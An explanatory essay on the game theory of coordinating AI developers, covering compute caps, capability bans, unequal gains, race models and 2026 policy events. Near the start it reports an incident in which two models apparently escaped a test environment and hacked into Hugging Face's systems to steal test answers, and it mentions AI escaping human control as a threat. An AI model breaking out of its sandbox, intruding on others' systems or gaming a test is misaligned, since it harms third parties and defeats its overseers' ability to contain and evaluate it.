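# Can uniform compute limits or capability bans sustain cooperation among AI developers who benefit unequally?

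## What problem is a common rule on AI development meant to solve?

A common rule on AI development is a law or agreement that holds every developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), whether a company or a state, to the same limit. The limit may be a threshold on compute, the computing work used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Above the threshold, a developer takes on extra duties or, if the threshold is a cap, may not train at all. The limit may also be a capability ban, which forbids building AI that can do a specified thing, such as design its own successor unaided, however little compute that takes. Either rule is uniform if its wording and limit are the same for every developer, however much it burdens each one. The restricted technique is whatever the rule forbids,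 whether a scale of training, a capability or a research method.

The case for a common rule begins with shared harm, meaning the loss that one developer's use of the restricted technique imposes on every developer, including itself. In the extreme case, an AI system escapes human control and ends the whole industry's business or does far greater damage. Milder cases have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face bore the direct damage, but alarm spread through all the leading companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

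A developer that counts only its own share of the harm scales up further than the developers would choose together. Suppose two developers can each scale up their training in steps. The first step earns a developer 6 (in any unit of value), the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1, and every step does 2 of harm to the developer that takes it and 2 to its rival. A developer that counts only the harm to itself takes three steps, because the fourth earns less than 2. But the third step earns 3 and does 4 of harm in total, so the two developers together would stop after the second. With five developers, the same step would do 10 of harm, and each developer would still count only its own 2. Including harm to people outside the industry would lower the sensible stopping point further.

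### Two games

The third step creates a small game between two developers, A and B. Each can either stop or race, which means taking the step. A developer that races gains b = 3 but causes a harm of c = 2 to each developer, including itself. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A races | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

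If B stops, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by stopping. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets −1 when both could have had 0 by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Both stopping would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither developer can bring it about alone.

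Now suppose the danger depends only on how far the most advanced developer has gone. The first developer to take the step causes the full harm of 4 to everyone, and a second developer that follows adds no further harm. The private gain is still 3.

| | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A races | −1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B stops, A now does better to stop as well (0 against −1). If B races, the damage occurs whatever A does, so A does better to race too and gain 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. It has two Nash equilibria, both stopping and both racing. Stopping is better for both, but the difficulty is getting there from racing, because the worst outcome for a developer is to stop alone. If A thinks B will stop with probability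 p, stopping is worth −4(1 − p) to A on average, while racing is worth −1 whatever B does, so A stops only if p is at least three quarters.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive both patterns of behaviour from one model. Two firms advance a technology, and a disaster would wipe out the profits of both. As in the second table, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. When the risk is low relative to the profit from scaling up, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

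The purpose of a common rule depends on which game the developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains 1 by breaking a promise to stop, whether or not the other keeps it, so the promise is worthless without a penalty greater than 1 for breaking it. In the stag hunt, a developer has no reason to cheat if it is sure its rival will cooperate, so the rule mostly has to provide that assurance.

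### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer that, as Fudenberg and Koh quote him. When the two shared a stage that week, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, and Amodei said he wished for Hassabis's longer timeline, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard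 to get.

Remarks like these fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both tables developers would rather all stop than all race. People usually interpret them as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* did that summer. The two games differ in what a developer would do once its rival had stopped, and nobody at Davos had to answer that. Amodei came closest when he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out. He seems to see a stag hunt with Hassabis and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma with Chinese developers.

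On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, Axios reported. On 28 July, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier"; Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately set the pace of the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

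The signatories differ on whether pacing would help and who should design it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to reacting in a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies designed the mechanism themselves before the government stepped in. Hassabis has proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a slowdown among the leading companies if it found major risks, according to Semafor.

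In September, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California made a more pointed request. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. Amodei came out for pacing the same month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). President Trump rebuked Amodei on social media for his position.

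### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives at lunch, and the leaders of six companies signed a different kind of document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). The six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

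The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms at length. There are four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
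- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices, and the text adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. It says companies "should" put the layers in place, and each signer also commits to doing so. The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or settle on one method of testing. It also contains no penalty, compute threshold, capability ban or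 limit on speed.

So the accord applies uniformly, as a common rule would, but it restricts no technique. A company can keep every one of its terms and train the next model as fast as its chips allow, which leaves the payoffs in both tables about where they were. The audits would not supply the assurance that a stag hunt needs, because auditors check that a company's controls are "operating as intended", and a rival could not learn from a clean report how fast the company is moving. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

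### Two objections

Sceptics argue that market leaders ask for limits on their own market to keep newcomers out. According to the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, Amodei's fears "conveniently" crush his competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz for the broader warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Amodei answers in Fortune (2026) that the effect depends on what the regulation consists of, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

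The payoff tables can't settle this dispute because they include only developers. A pause that averts a disaster and a pause that lets a few companies stop competing and keep their prices up would both count as Pareto improvements among the developers. Antitrust law exists because of the second kind. A developer may also want both to prevent harm and to protect its profits, so showing that a rule would profit Anthropic does not show that the harm is imaginary. It does give outsiders a reason to check whom the rule binds before they trust the companies that ask for it.

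The other objection is that a slowdown would give China the lead. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers both fear this, as Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, close the gap. The objection's force depends on the kind of harm. If a third developer stays outside the rule and races, then in the first table it does 2 of harm to A and to B whatever they do, but they are still better off by 1 each if they both stop than if they both race. In the second table the outsider does the full 4 of harm by itself, so stopping prevents none of it. A and B would end up at −4 each if they stopped, compared with −1 each if they raced. These figures leave out any sales or military advantage they would lose to the outsider. So when the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, a rule has to include every developer that could take the lead.

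Some people think bringing China in is less hopeless than it sounds. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei are among the most powerful and capable people alive, and that they all say the risk is huge but don't seem to be trying very hard. She asks what exactly stops them from agreeing among themselves and then approaching China's leader. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Events in September were a partial and discouraging test of Grace's question. Within weeks of all four men speaking up for pacing, their companies signed a joint document that didn't mention pace, although the host's opposition to slowing down makes this weaker evidence.

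### Unequal developers

In both tables A and B are identical, so each gives up the same amount by choosing "stop". Real developers differ in how much compute they own, how skilled their researchers are, how far ahead they are and how dangerous they think the technology is. At Davos, Amodei expected AI better than humans at everything in perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. Support for "Pacing the Frontier" was also uneven. According to a count that thezvi reprints, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed within a day or so, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, and xAI was missing. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and some of the variation may only reflect where the organisers had friends, but companies this different probably don't all consider the danger equally serious.

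A uniform rule does not adjust for any of this. A cap on compute holds back a developer that already has the chips to exceed it, but for now it has no effect on one that could not have reached the cap for years. Under a ban on automating AI research, the developer closest to making it work loses the most, while a rival that thinks such research would end in disaster may believe it gains more from the ban than it gives up.

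## When does one rule leave every developer better off, although they gain unequally from what it forbids?

A ban can make some developers give up more than others and still leave all of them better off, because it also protects each one from the harm the others would have done to it. A small model extends the prisoner's dilemma between A and B to any number of unequal developers and shows how unequal they can be while all still benefit from the ban.

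Suppose n developers each choose whether to use the restricted technique. As before, each use earns the user b and costs every developer c, but b may now differ from one developer to the next. So by using the technique a developer changes its own payoff by b − c, whatever the others do, and it goes ahead if b is greater than c. If all n go ahead, each of them suffers the harm n times over and ends up with b − nc. Under a ban that everyone obeys, each gets 0. A developer would therefore use the technique if left to itself, and yet prefer a ban to a free-for-all, if

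c < b < nc.

When every developer's b lies in this range, the ban is a Pareto improvement. For A and B, b was 3, which lies between c = 2 and nc = 4. The top of the range is n times the bottom, so among three developers, one can gain almost three times as much from the technique as another, and both will still prefer the ban. Among ten developers, one can gain almost ten times as much as another.

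Take three developers, X, Y and Z, and let c = 4, so that the range runs from 4 to 12.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private gain (b) | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Payoff if all three use the technique | −1 | −5 | −7 |
| Payoff under a ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three prefer the ban. X benefits least from it, because all three escape the same 12 of harm and X gives up the most in return. The requirement that a party prefer joining an agreement to having no agreement is its participation condition. Z meets it with 7 to spare and X with only 1, so if X's private gain grew from 11 to 13, X would refuse. (Joining is also different from obeying: X could earn 7 by breaking the ban while the others kept it.)

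### A larger total with a loser in it

If X's private gain rises to 15 and nothing else changes, then without a ban X gets 3, Y gets −5 and Z gets −7, for a total of −9. A ban raises the total to 0 but leaves X 3 worse off, so X has no reason to join without compensation. Y and Z gain 12 between them, so they could compensate X for the 3 it loses and still be 9 better off. Such a side payment, which may be money, technology or access, would make the ban a Pareto improvement.

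Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires every developer to gain. If all the developers would otherwise use the technique, a ban raises their combined payoff as long as their average private gain is below nc, but it benefits every developer only if the largest private gain is below nc. Here nc is 12 and the average private gain is 9, so a ban raises the total, but it leaves X worse off because X's private gain is 15. Showing that an AI race would destroy more value than it creates therefore doesn't establish whether the developer with the most to gain would agree to end it.

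Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for pacing in September. By doing so, each implied that his company was like the X that gains 11. But a company like the X that gains 15 could have said the same, because the statements committed nobody to anything.

### What the others would do anyway

In both examples, all three developers would have used the technique without a ban. If X's gain is 11 again, Y's is still 7 and Z's falls to 2, Z won't use the technique even without a ban, because it would gain less than the 4 of harm it would do to itself. Only X and Y would use it, so each developer would suffer 8 of harm instead of 12. X would end up with 3, Y with −1 and Z with −8. A ban still raises the total, from −6 to 0, and benefits Y and Z, but X loses 3.

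X has the same private gain as in the first example and suffers the same harm from each use. It gained 1 from the ban in that example and loses 3 in this one only because Z would have stayed out even without the ban, so Z's promise to stay out is worth nothing to X.

If m developers would use the technique without a rule, a ban benefits any one of them only if that developer's b is less than mc. Developers that would not have used it gain the full mc. When m is 1, the only user would benefit from a ban if its b were below c, but then it would not have used the technique. So in this model, a developer that would be the only user of a technique always loses from a ban on it.

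A long list of signatories is easy to overrate. If a hundred countries with no frontier developers signed a compute cap, X would gain nothing from their signatures. But if Z caught up and its private gain rose from 2 to 5, X would go from losing 3 under the ban to gaining 1, even though Z's progress would otherwise hurt X.

### Does a greater danger help?

Support for a ban does not always grow as the technique becomes more dangerous. With private gains of 11, 7 and 5, support appears and disappears as c rises.

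| Harm per use (c) | Users without a ban | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Z's payoff | Who loses by a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | X, Y, Z | 2 | −2 | −4 | X |
| 4 | X, Y, Z | −1 | −5 | −7 | nobody |
| 5.25 | X, Y | 0.5 | −3.5 | −10.5 | X |
| 6 | X, Y | −1 | −5 | −12 | nobody |
| 8 | X | 3 | −8 | −8 | X |
| 12 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody |

At c = 3, the harm is too small for X to want a ban, but at c = 4 all three developers want one. Once c passes 5, Z stops using the technique even without a ban, and X turns against the ban because there is one fewer user causing harm. By c = 6, the harm from two users is enough for X to support the ban again. Above 7, Y also stops, leaving X as the only user with nothing to gain from a ban. Above 11, nobody would use the technique, so the ban changes nothing.

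*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that once developers count the existential risk, restraint by all is better for every developer than acceleration by all, even if their gains are extremely unequal. It concedes that unequal gains threaten this conclusion, but argues that a catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who built the system.

That claim is wrong in the model above. Suppose two developers would gain 100 and 10 from using the technique. The first benefits from a ban only if both would otherwise use the technique and c is above 50. But if c is above 50, the second developer wouldn't use it even without a ban. So whatever the value of c, a ban that stops anyone can't benefit both. The paper compares restraint by all with acceleration by all, which is the right comparison only if all would accelerate without the ban.

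A uniform ban can leave every developer better off despite greater inequality if the harm depends only on the most advanced developer, as in the stag hunt. Suppose two developers would gain 100 and 10 from using a capability, the first use harms each of them by 150, and the second adds no harm. Once one uses it, the other does too, and they end up at −50 and −140. A ban leaves both at 0, which is better for each, although one stood to gain ten times as much as the other. The limit on inequality therefore comes from the assumption that harms add up. The harms from separate accidents do add up, and small independent chances of a disaster very nearly do. If one lab's breakthrough would doom everyone whatever the rest did, inequality matters much less, provided that even the largest private gain is smaller than the harm.

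### When developers disagree about the harm

So far X, Y and Z have agreed on c, but real experts disagree widely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threat AI may pose to humanity, while his fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismiss such concerns as overblown.

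If each developer acts on its own estimate of the harm c, it uses the technique when its gain b exceeds that estimate, and it prefers a ban when b is less than m times the estimate. Both choices depend only on the ratio of b to the estimate, so a developer that thinks the harm is half as large behaves the same as one that stands to gain twice as much.

If the gains are again 11, 7 and 5, but Y and Z estimate c at 4 while X estimates it at 3, X expects to end up with 11 − 9 = 2 without a ban, so it refuses one. If Y and Z are right, the ban would leave X 1 better off, and good evidence about the harm would persuade it to join without any payment. Evidence would not be enough if X's private gain were 15. X would then lose by the ban at any agreed c below 15, because Y and Z would stop the activity on their own before the harm became large enough to make X favor a ban. Outsiders may not be able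 to tell whether X is refusing because it doubts the danger or because it gains so much that it would have to be paid to join.

A more worried rival can also prevent a ban. Suppose X and Y estimate c at 4 and Z estimates it at 6. Z now expects to gain 5 and lose 6 from using the technique, so it doesn't use it. X then expects only one other user and a payoff of 3, so it refuses the ban. Z might threaten to use the technique unless there is a ban, but X has little reason to believe this, since by Z's own estimate carrying out the threat would leave it worse off by 1.

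*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries deciding on a moratorium on superintelligence, leaves out this complication. It treats the harm from an unaligned superintelligence as one objective number that is the same for both countries. Its limitations section conjectures that differing beliefs about that harm, and what each side knows of the other's beliefs, would affect when a moratorium is rational. The case of X, Y and Z supports this conjecture, since a change in one developer's belief is enough to turn another developer against the ban.

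It is also hard for others to check what a developer believes about the harm, and a developer that hopes for a side payment has a motive to understate the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues study a related problem between a regulator and a single developer. In their model, the developer is more optimistic than society about the damage its algorithm might do, nobody else can observe its beliefs, and it cannot be persuaded to change them. A tax equal to the harm, the usual remedy in economics, fails here because a developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little tax, and so releases too readily. Their solution doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first either allows a release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, then uses the trial's results to permit a wider release or withdraw the algorithm.

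Such a trial could also help X, Y and Z by replacing their three guesses about c with a measurement. But the paper considers only one developer, so it leaves out the risk that a rival races ahead during the trial. A trial on users also comes too late for any harm that arises during training.

### Schelling's hockey helmets

Much of this reasoning goes back to Schelling (1973), *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which begins with a 1969 Newsweek report on ice hockey, published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, swore that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he still played without one. According to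 Taipei Times (2005), players who choose not to wear helmets almost always favour a compulsory rule when they vote in secret.

The economist Thomas Schelling treats wearing a helmet as one of many choices between two options where each person's decision affects the others. He calls a choice's effect on the person who makes it the internality, and its effect on everyone else the externality. In the b, c, n model, the internality of using the technique is b − c, and the externality is a harm of c to each of the others. Problems arise when the two have opposite signs and the total externality is larger.

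For most of the paper he assumes that everyone is alike and looks for k, the size of the smallest group that would gain by holding back even if nobody else did. In the b, c, n model, each member of a group that holds back gives up b and saves c for every member, so k is the smallest whole number above b/c. When developers gain unequally, each has its own k, calculated the same way. If c = 4 and b is 11 for X, 7 for Y and 5 for Z, X benefits only if a rule stops at least three users, while Y and Z each need it to stop only two.

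So Y and Z could make a pact without X. If they both stopped while X carried on, each would get −4, whereas if all three carried on, Y would get −5 and Z −7. X would get 7 and contribute nothing. Schelling expects the members of such a group to resent the free riders but still be better off for having joined. The pact would be worth just as much to Y and Z if X gained 15 and refused a general ban. The other developers can therefore still benefit from a rule among themselves when the one with the most to gain refuses to join, at least when harms add up.

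Schelling uses two maritime examples to show how outsiders affect partial agreements. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, and others who use the light for free do them no harm. Whalers who ration their catch need the number of outsiders to stay low, because if enough people hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will gain from their restraint. The pact between Y and Z is like the lighthouse. The stag hunt is a more extreme version of the whaling case, because a single outsider can make a pact worthless.

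Towards the end, Schelling lets people differ, first in how much they would lose by holding back, with the externality the same for everyone. In the case he draws, a group of between about 30 and 90 per cent of the population could gain by holding back together, if it consists of those who lose least by doing so. The last 10 per cent would lose too much to join, and developers like the X that gains 15 are in their position. He then makes this loss the same for everyone and varies how much people suffer from what others do. Here a group of up to about 80 per cent can gain. The total gain is highest if everybody holds back, but the 20 per cent who are least sensitive to the harm then lose unless the rest share the proceeds with them. Schelling means real differences in sensitivity, but a developer that merely believes the harm is small would act in the same way.

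When the outcome with the highest total benefit leaves some people worse off, he suggests compensation, a lottery or taking turns. Taking turns works less well for AI developers than for deer hunters, because a developer that has used a technique once keeps what it learned.

He also points out that a rule can itself change the payoffs, an effect the b, c, n model leaves out. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player whose league requires batting helmets. Similarly, investors may think a developer that pauses alone is in trouble, but they learn nothing about any one company from a pause that the law requires of everyone. A developer would then lose less from a ban than from the same restraint adopted alone.

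Schelling acknowledges that his analysis does not specify the order in which people choose, how they find out what others have done, or how they bargain. He also warns that people who discipline themselves for their common benefit may be conspirators setting up a monopoly. Neither the b, c, n model nor the tables for A and B can be used to distinguish such a conspiracy from other cooperation.

### Two firms that build on each other

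X, Y and Z work side by side, but many AI products pass through two firms in turn: one builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it to a particular job, such as writing up clinical notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a game to study how a safety standard affects such a pair. The simplest version of the game has four steps.

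1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the general developer, for the specialist or for both.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The general developer makes the model safe up to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level.
4. The specialist may raise the level further, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds, and sells the product.

Revenue equals the final level of safety, so customers pay for safety and both firms want some. Either firm can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

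If the general developer and the specialist split revenue equally and no rule binds them, the general developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Each stops there because more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up at 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. Each would have made a profit of 0.25 if both had contributed 0.5, but neither does so because half of the revenue from its additional work would go to its partner.

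The table shows what happens under different standards, using the formulas of Laufer and colleagues and keeping the equal split throughout.

| Standard | Safety when the specialist takes over | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
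| 0.5 for both | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Requiring the specialist to meet a standard of 0.49 makes the product less safe. The general developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 whatever state the model arrives in, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all the work, barely breaks even, and stops at the legal minimum of 0.49.

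If the firms split revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has this effect. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.5 or above, the standard can't lower safety, because the specialist must reach at least the old level. Renegotiating the split doesn't help. When the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit under the 0.49 standard, the general developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, and safety still ends at 0.49.

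A strong standard for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the general developer collects all the benefit. When the specialist's standard is 1, the general developer does just enough work to keep the specialist from walking away. Adding a standard of 0.5 for the general developer prevents this, and both firms then earn more than they did without any rule. Promises to do more would not have achieved this without standards to bind both firms. The specialist moves last and would do better to cut its contribution back to 0.25, and the general developer, knowing this, would not keep its own promise either.

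Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects hold beyond these numbers. In the simple version, some weak standard on the specialist backfires for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. There is also always a pair of standards, set slightly above what each firm would do without a rule, that benefits both. In a fuller version, where the firms also invest in performance, the backfiring result holds if both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The mutual-benefit result also requires that work on safety doesn't make work on performance too much cheaper.

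The pair of standards that helps both firms requires equal effort, 0.5 from each, but it is not strictly uniform because one standard is twice the other. In this example, no single standard applied to both firms benefits both. A uniform standard of 0.5 constrains only the general developer, because the specialist inherits a model that already complies. The general developer's profit drops to 0.125, while the specialist's rises to 0.313.

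The model omits shared harm. An unsafe product reduces the two firms' revenue but harms no one else, so a standard that suits both firms could still be far too low for the public. There is also only one general developer, so no rival can undercut it, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later work. They assume that the specialist can't make the AI model less safe by adapting it, although they note that this can happen in practice. They also assume penalties strict enough that neither firm ignores its standard.

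## Why might a developer that is ahead, or one that is behind, refuse?

In the examples with X, Y and Z, developers affect one another only through the shared harm. Real developers also compete for customers, and states compete for military advantage, so part of what one gains, the others lose. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders as choosing between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks losing control. The b, c, n model covers only the risk of losing control.

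A simple way to add rivalry is to subtract the average gain of a developer's rivals from the developer's private gain. The difference is the developer's edge.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private gain (b) | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Average gain of the two rivals | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Edge | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Payoff if all three use the technique and c = 4 | −7 | −13 | −16 |

The edges add up to zero because each developer's gain is the others' loss. So if the technique does no shared harm, a ban only redistributes value, with X losing 5, Y gaining 1 and Z gaining 4. If the technique does cause shared harm, X loses its edge of 5 under a ban but avoids harm of 3c, so it accepts the ban once 3c reaches 5, or c is about 1.7. Without rivalry, c had to be nearly 3.7 for X to accept.

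Rivalry makes X more willing to accept a ban, because the ban also takes the technique away from Y and Z. Without rivalry, the X that gained 15 from the technique refused a ban when c was 4. With rivalry, X joins because its edge over the others is only 9, which is less than the 12 of harm it would escape.

The edges depend on the differences between the developers' gains, not on how large the gains are. If the technique earned every developer another 100, the edges would still be 5, −1 and −4. At c = 1.8, X would accept a ban on a technique worth 111, 107 and 105 to the three developers, where its edge is 5, but refuse a ban on one worth 8, 2 and 2, where its edge is 6. A developer can therefore truthfully call a technique enormously valuable and still lose little when everyone gives it up.

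Subtracting all of the rivals' average gain is an extreme assumption. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains more profit from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival, so both profit when they advance together. If X subtracted only half of that average, it would need a c of about 2.7.

With rivalry, a developer still uses the technique whenever b is greater than c, because its own restraint does not reduce what its rivals earn. At c = 8, only X would use the technique, for a payoff of 3, and a ban would still make it worse off.

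### Widening a lead or closing it

The developer with the largest edge from a technique need not be the one that is ahead overall. Suppose X leads the industry, Y is second and Z trails. A method that works best with a huge stock of chips might bring X, Y and Z gains of 11, 7 and 5, and X resists a ban on it. A cheap way to train good models might bring them gains of 5, 7 and 11. Their edges are then −4, −1 and 5, and Z resists a ban. If this method does a harm of c = 1, a ban makes X better off by 7 and Y by 4, while Z loses 2.

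*The Tragedy of Productivity* recounts how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, caught up in early 2025 by reaching frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training than its richer rivals used. A ban on such training methods would have benefited the companies with the most chips, however safe the methods were.

This helps in judging the suspicion that leading companies ask for rules to keep others out. A leader's support for banning something that would have helped its rivals catch up is weak evidence of danger, because the leader would benefit from the ban anyway. Its support is much better evidence when the ban covers something that would have widened its own lead.

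A lead is also worth less if the leader's knowledge spreads to its rivals. In Gan's companion model of countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month by picking up what the leader has learned.

### The first race model

Most formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the safety level that team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

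A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on enmity (e) and its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.3. Its chance of success is then about s − 0.3, so overtaking is worth that much to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. The runner-up does better by overtaking only if s is above 0.6. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.6, which deters the runner-up but leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum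 of 1, so with no lead it takes no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues do not study a common rule, but their payoffs show who would resist one. Suppose a rule requires complete safety from both teams. The leader still wins, because it is more capable, and its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1. The runner-up's rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Both gain, but only the runner-up has a reason to cheat. It could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7. The leader already wins, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. If e were 1, the runner-up would get 0 with or without the rule and would have no reason to join.

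A rule that holds back only the leader shrinks the lead, so if the rule later breaks down, the teams race again with less safety than before.

Armstrong and colleagues' best-known finding is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse for pacing. It is harder to sustain when firms hide their progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Firms in their model keep watching and adjusting, whereas teams in the older model choose only once.

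### When the prize outweighs the danger

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, removes that limit. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them is first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most thinking tasks. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm.

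Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and a country that accelerates alone comes first three times out of four. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 2, a quarter of the difference between first and second place. If the harm that both countries suffer when either accelerates is less than 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more than 2, they are in what amounts to a stag hunt. In both games, a country whose rival accelerates always does better to accelerate too, since it suffers the harm either way.

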